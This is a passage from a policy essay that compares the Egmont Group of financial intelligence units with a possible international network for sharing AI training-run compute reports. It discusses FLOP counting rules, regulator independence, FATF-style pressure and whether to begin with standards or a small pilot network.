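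The weakness is that countries compete for these projects. In the same model, India would rise from fifth to second among the ranked countries if it got data centers running a year sooner. A country that slowed companies down to enforce a reporting rule could lose their investment to one that didn't, so the members would have to impose the condition together. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy do want democracies to pool their land, electricity and capital, but in a coalition that includes the United States rather than disciplining it.

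### Would a consensus body ever act?

A body that decides by consensus would probably never suspend the United States for withholding reports. Egmont took almost twenty months to suspend Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and its members didn't depend on Russia for most of their information. Compute regulators would depend on the United States for most of theirs, and their countries would also need American chips and cloud services. An ally that wanted to block suspension could reasonably object that the network would lose most of its value, and the Chair could hardly dismiss that objection as unsubstantiated.

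One way round this is to make the first penalty automatic. The founding agreement could stop any member from receiving reports for 30 days if an independent panel found that it had leaked one, unless the members agreed to restore its access sooner. The member's allies would then need a consensus to end the punishment, whereas under Egmont's procedure they can block a punishment by withholding their agreement. The United States might accept this for leaks, since its companies' reports would be the most exposed, but it would have little reason to accept an automatic penalty for failing to report.

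Individual members could also decide, without a vote, to stop sending reports to the United States, as many FIUs reportedly did with Russia's unit. If all of them did so, the United States would stop receiving reports on the other 28 percent of computing power. But each government would be tempted to keep sending them, because American officials could reward it with reports they withheld from the others.

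Leaving an American leak unpunished could also make the network less useful to everyone, because other members might cut their reports down to bare FLOP totals. They might still prefer that to suspending the United States, since they would at least keep receiving reports of training runs in American data centers.

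## What does Egmont rest on that compute regulators lack?

The Egmont Group relies on standards, inspections and penalties that another organisation provides. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) defines what a financial intelligence unit is, has evaluators check each country's unit, and lists the countries that fall short, which gives their governments a reason to improve. Compute regulators have no equivalent organisation. They could probably write the missing technical rules themselves within a year or two, but agreeing on what wrongdoing the reports should prevent would be much harder.

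### Standards from outside

The charter now takes its definition of an FIU directly from FATF's Recommendation 29. The Egmont Group also reprints FATF's explanatory note as an appendix, and the note is equally binding on members. It calls for operational analysis, which traces particular people and sums of money, and strategic analysis, which looks for patterns across many reports. Under the note, which also appears in CFATF's *Recommendation 29*, an FIU must be free to decide what it analyses, requests and passes on.

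The Egmont Group allows only one FIU per country. It rates this as a high-risk requirement because members need to be confident that they have a single counterpart in each country. An analyst in Brussels with a question about Singapore therefore knows which office to write to and roughly what it can look up. An official with a question about a data center in Texas has no equivalent office to write to, since no American federal agency collects compulsory training-run reports.

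FATF also requires countries to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, a step Egmont calls the cornerstone of a solid system. If laundering were legal in Singapore, banks there would have nothing to report, and the FIU would have little to tell Belgium about the café's money.

Even the duty to help foreign units exists outside Egmont. Under FATF's Recommendation 40, in the text CFATF publishes, countries should make sure their authorities can cooperate rapidly with foreign counterparts, both on request and unprompted. A unit that left Egmont would lose access to the network, but its country would still have to exchange information to meet FATF's standard.

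Two United Nations conventions, on organised crime (2000) and corruption (2003), strongly encourage countries to set up an FIU, according to Transparency International's *Financial intelligence units* (2019). By July 2017, 160 jurisdictions had one. Egmont could hardly have grown to 186 members if governments had not had these other reasons to create FIUs.

### Evaluations and lists

Egmont doesn't have to inspect its own members because it can rely on mutual evaluations. Its regional representatives check the published reports for weak ratings (the lower two of four grades) on the country's rules for its FIU, its rules on international cooperation, how well it cooperates in practice, and how well it uses financial intelligence.

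A weak grade matters to Egmont only if the FIU contributed to it, so the representatives check the evaluators' text for specific failings, such as late answers to foreign units or poor protection of the information those units sent. If the country is already fixing a legal gap under FATF's supervision, Egmont monitors that work and takes over only if it stalls.

FATF gives governments a reason to act on the results. Under the new round of evaluations, each country receives a list of the most important improvements and has three years to make them, according to FATF (2026). A country with strategic weaknesses can go on the "grey list", which means it has committed to an action plan and FATF monitors its progress. The "black list", for the most serious cases, consists of Iran and North Korea, against which FATF calls for countermeasures, and Myanmar, for which it calls for extra checks on customers.

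The grey list is milder. FATF's *grey list* (2026) encourages countries to consider the listing when they assess risk, but it does not call for extra checks and discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that when the list changed in October 2026, the American FIU told US financial institutions to consider FATF's position in reviewing their policies. A bank in a listed country can expect more questions from its partners in New York, which gives it a reason to press its government for reform.

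The Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how this can bring Egmont a new member. In October 2022, the country agreed to an action plan that included giving its FIU adequate resources and training in analysis. FATF judged the plan substantially complete in June 2026. The unit joined Egmont in July, and the country left the grey list in October. The listing may not have been the only reason the unit joined, but the plan specifically covered the FIU. Monaco left the list at the same time, after completing a programme to resource its FIU and sending more requests abroad to trace and seize criminal assets.

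This pressure has limits. Haiti has been working on its plan since June 2021 and has missed every deadline. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation*, a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, reports that FATF has expressed significant concern about Vietnam's pace and will consider its next steps if Vietnam does not improve. Russia was on neither list in June 2026, although FATF has suspended its membership. None of the 22 countries and territories on the grey list that month was a G7 member. The lists put the most pressure on countries that need foreign banks more than those banks need their business, so a similar list for computing would be least effective against the countries that host most of the chips.

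### What Egmont added

Egmont has supplemented FATF's standards with its own rules on independence. Egmont Group's *Understanding FIU Operational Independence and Autonomy* (2018) gave units a checklist for assessing themselves, but Egmont did not add 18 binding requirements to its charter until November 2025. Existing members have until November 2028 to comply and can apply for longer, so at least ten years will have passed between the checklist and the first sanction for ignoring the requirements.

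The head of a unit must win the job on merit and can lose it only for documented poor performance or breach of duty. The head hires the staff, and no parent agency may reassign them. Analysts need protection from lawsuits and prosecution over good-faith work, because otherwise people could use the courts to obstruct the unit. The unit decides which cases to close, who may see its files, and how to answer foreign requests. It must also account for what it does, for example by reporting to parliament. The charter traces only four of the 18 requirements directly to FATF's criteria, so most are Egmont's own.

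Many units may have trouble complying. Transparency International's *Financial intelligence units*, published in June 2026, draws on research in 20 countries and finds that gaps in independence, powers, reporting rules and access to data make FIUs less effective. These weaknesses persist in many places more than thirty years after Egmont's first meeting, even though FATF evaluates countries against the standards and lists those that fall short. We should expect compute regulators to be at least as uneven.

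If national law requires a memorandum of understanding between two financial intelligence units (FIUs), both FATF and Egmont expect the FIU to sign promptly and with as many partners as it can. Egmont wants the FIU to sign for itself, but tolerates a requirement for ministry approval if the ministry can't refuse a lawful agreement.

Egmont prefers its members to do without memoranda because signing one for every pair of members would take too long. Its 186 members form 17,205 pairs. If they signed 47 agreements a year, the number signed at the July 2025 plenary, they would need 366 years to cover every pair. Ten compute regulators would need only 45 agreements, so the paperwork would be a minor burden for them.

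### What compute regulators have so far

| Foundation | FIUs | Compute regulators, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to prevent | Money laundering and terrorist financing | None agreed |
| National agency | One per country, to a common definition | Only the EU's AI Office receives FLOP figures |
| Report | Suspicious transaction report | The EU's notice |
| Counting method | Not needed for suspicions | The EU's guidelines; other laws have their own rules |
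| Outside assessor | FATF and its regional partners | None |
| Pressure on governments | Grey and black lists | None |
| Legal basis for exchange | Recommendation 40, plus memoranda where needed | In the EU, a confidentiality agreement with each country |

A common way of counting FLOP looks like the easiest of these to supply. Without one, regulators could record different totals for the same run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model's main training and another 3 × 10^25 for further training in which the model attempts problems and learns from the results. If the reporting threshold were 10^26, a country that counted both would record 1.1 × 10^26 and require a report, while one that counted only the main training would not.

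The chip-based formula can also give a wrong estimate. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. If a regulator knew only the type of chip and assumed 8-bit arithmetic when the developer had used 16-bit, its estimate would be about double the true figure. Adding a field for the number format to the form would prevent this error.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* considers other measures, such as how fast chips move data in and out of memory, but judges them too complex and variable to serve as the main trigger. It also warns that better algorithms will make any fixed threshold obsolete, and suggests that experts revise it regularly. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then in three years a run of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could produce a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Members of an exchange would have to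 revise their thresholds together, because a country that lowered its threshold first would receive reports on runs that its partners would not hear about.

These problems are technical, and a dozen engineers could settle most of them in a few meetings. An outsider can at least recalculate a FLOP count, whereas financial intelligence units have managed for three decades with reports that rest on a bank employee's judgement.

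A standard report is further off. The G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have come closest to an international form for AI developers. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questionnaire is voluntary, and as launched it asked about matters such as risk management, security and governance but did not require the size, dates and location of each training run. A regulator could therefore learn a lot about a company's policies from it and still not know about its largest training run. However, the questionnaire launched only about sixteen months after the G7 adopted the code, so a common form need not take a decade.

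### Agencies, institutes and assessors

Few of the agencies that receive AI companies' filings would pass Egmont's test of independence. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which both promotes and regulates Europe's AI industry, and South Korea's science ministry has the same two roles. A small unit inside either body could still qualify if it had its own head, staff, servers and locked offices. These would be cheap to set up, but it would be harder to persuade a minister not to ask the unit what it had learned about a foreign competitor.

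Many governments also have an institute that tests AI models, and an international network of these institutes has existed since 2024. It met in Seoul this year. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Egmont began with a similar number of units, thirteen.

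But the institutes mostly compare methods for testing models. At the end of 2025 their network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK Government, which coordinates it, presented the change as a renewed focus on measurement and evaluation. That focus may help here, because working out how much computing power was used to train a model is a measurement problem, and governments that dislike regulation could perhaps still send engineers to discuss it.

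The institutes' main weakness is that they may have no reports to share. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's institute depends on companies' goodwill and that its access to models before release has been under threat. An institute in that position would be reckless to pass a developer's plans to nine foreign governments without asking the developer, who could stop cooperating. A bank can't respond that way to its FIU because the law requires it to report.

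Bilateral agreements have gone a little further. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), it puts more emphasis on sharing information about the risks and capabilities of the most advanced models, and the two will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The partnership resembles a memorandum between two FIUs, except that neither country has compulsory training-run reports to send under it.

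No international body assesses compute regulators as FATF assesses FIUs. The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel summarises research and the dialogue is a forum for governments and others, but neither was set up to collect companies' reports or to grade national regulators. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes an oversight council under the G7, the OECD or the UN that would go much further, but governments would first have to accept binding limits on AI. Dario Amodei has proposed American legislation to slow the development of the most powerful models. It could give the United States reports to share but would not create an international assessor.

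A small group could assess its members with a simpler process than FATF's. Two experts from other members could visit a regulator for a week, use public estimates to pick five large models trained in the country, and ask to see the report on each. The regulator then couldn't steer them towards models it had on file. If it produced only three of the five reports, the experts would ask whether the law, the companies or the filing system was to blame. However, the experts would see confidential information about leading developers, and some governments would refuse to admit experts from a rival country.

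### Private criminals and national champions

FIUs mostly pursue people whom every government claims to oppose. When Singapore helps Belgium trace a drug dealer's money, it gives up no interest it could openly defend. But a training-run report will often concern a company that one government supports with contracts, cheap electricity or export licences, partly so that it can beat foreign companies.

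Financial intelligence can be political too. Some politicians launder money, and some governments use their FIU against opponents. Egmont has struggled with politicized cases, such as Russia's and Colombia's. But those cases are a small part of its members' work, and the rest continues in the meantime. For compute regulators, politically sensitive cases could be most of the work.

Governments also disagree about whether AI needs regulating at all. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, describes the White House's "steadfast opposition to regulating AI". Opinion in the president's party is divided, since seven of the 26 founding members of the congressional AI safety caucus are Republicans. Still, an American official would find it hard to justify sending reports on American companies to Brussels when their own government thinks the European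 rules are a mistake.

Governments could get around this by making the offence procedural. Many countries let travellers carry any amount of cash across the border but penalise them for failing to declare a large sum. FATF considers these penalties important enough to include in Bosnia and Herzegovina's action plan. Governments could likewise agree that a developer must report a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and that concealing one is an offence, without agreeing that such runs are dangerous.

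They could also start with conduct that nearly all of them oppose, such as a terrorist group renting chips through a front company, a criminal gang training a model on stolen computing power, or thieves trying to copy a finished model. A request about any of these would look much like an ordinary FIU request. A network limited to such cases would be easy to join, but they probably involve much smaller runs than those at the leading companies, so the network would miss what worries most advocates of reporting.

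### Standards first, or a small network first?

If governments followed FATF's example, they would first agree on what developers must report, how to count it, and who should receive it. Every country would then have comparable reports to share when the exchange opened, and a government that refused to collect them would be breaking a standard. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* accepts that voluntary schemes may help at first, but argues that they won't be enough because the incentives to defect are too strong.

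This route is slow, and one major country could hold it up for years. To include the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, negotiators would have to write a standard that a White House opposed to regulation could accept. Better algorithms might also make the agreed threshold irrelevant by the time anyone ratified it.

The other route is to start as Egmont did, with a few willing agencies and no charter. They could run a trial in which each agency receives the same description of a fictional training run, calculates its size and fills in a draft form, and then compare their answers. If one regulator got 8 × 10^25 and another 1.6 × 10^26, they would have found the number-format problem without exposing any company's secrets. They could also test how long a question took to reach the right person, and draft a model memorandum.

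Egmont's early years offer some support for this approach. Its members influenced the standards even without a charter. They agreed on a definition of an FIU in 1996, and FATF adopted a very similar one in 2003, which Egmont now uses. Compute regulators who wrote a good counting rule could likewise hope that a larger body would adopt it later.

When the thirteen units met in Brussels, many of them already had reports and shared a broad idea of what the reports were for. A 1988 UN convention had obliged countries to make laundering drug money a crime. FATF began work in 1989 and issued its first recommendations in 1990, and a 1991 European directive made banks report their suspicions. The units' success is therefore weak evidence about whether agencies without reports can build a useful exchange.

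Much of Egmont's growth came after FATF had made an FIU part of its standards, and countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo built up their units under pressure from FATF's lists. Egmont's early years are therefore not evidence that an informal group can become worldwide by its own efforts. One success is also too little to generalise from, because informal networks of officials that ended after a few meetings rarely leave a history.

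A small network looks like the better start, mainly because it is cheap and can draft the technical standards that a larger agreement would need. The AI Office and South Korea's ministry could begin with a counting rule and a common form, and invite testing institutes to help. They should wait to exchange real reports until at least two members legally require developers to file them. Otherwise the group would depend on voluntary reports, which a developer with something to hide would not file.
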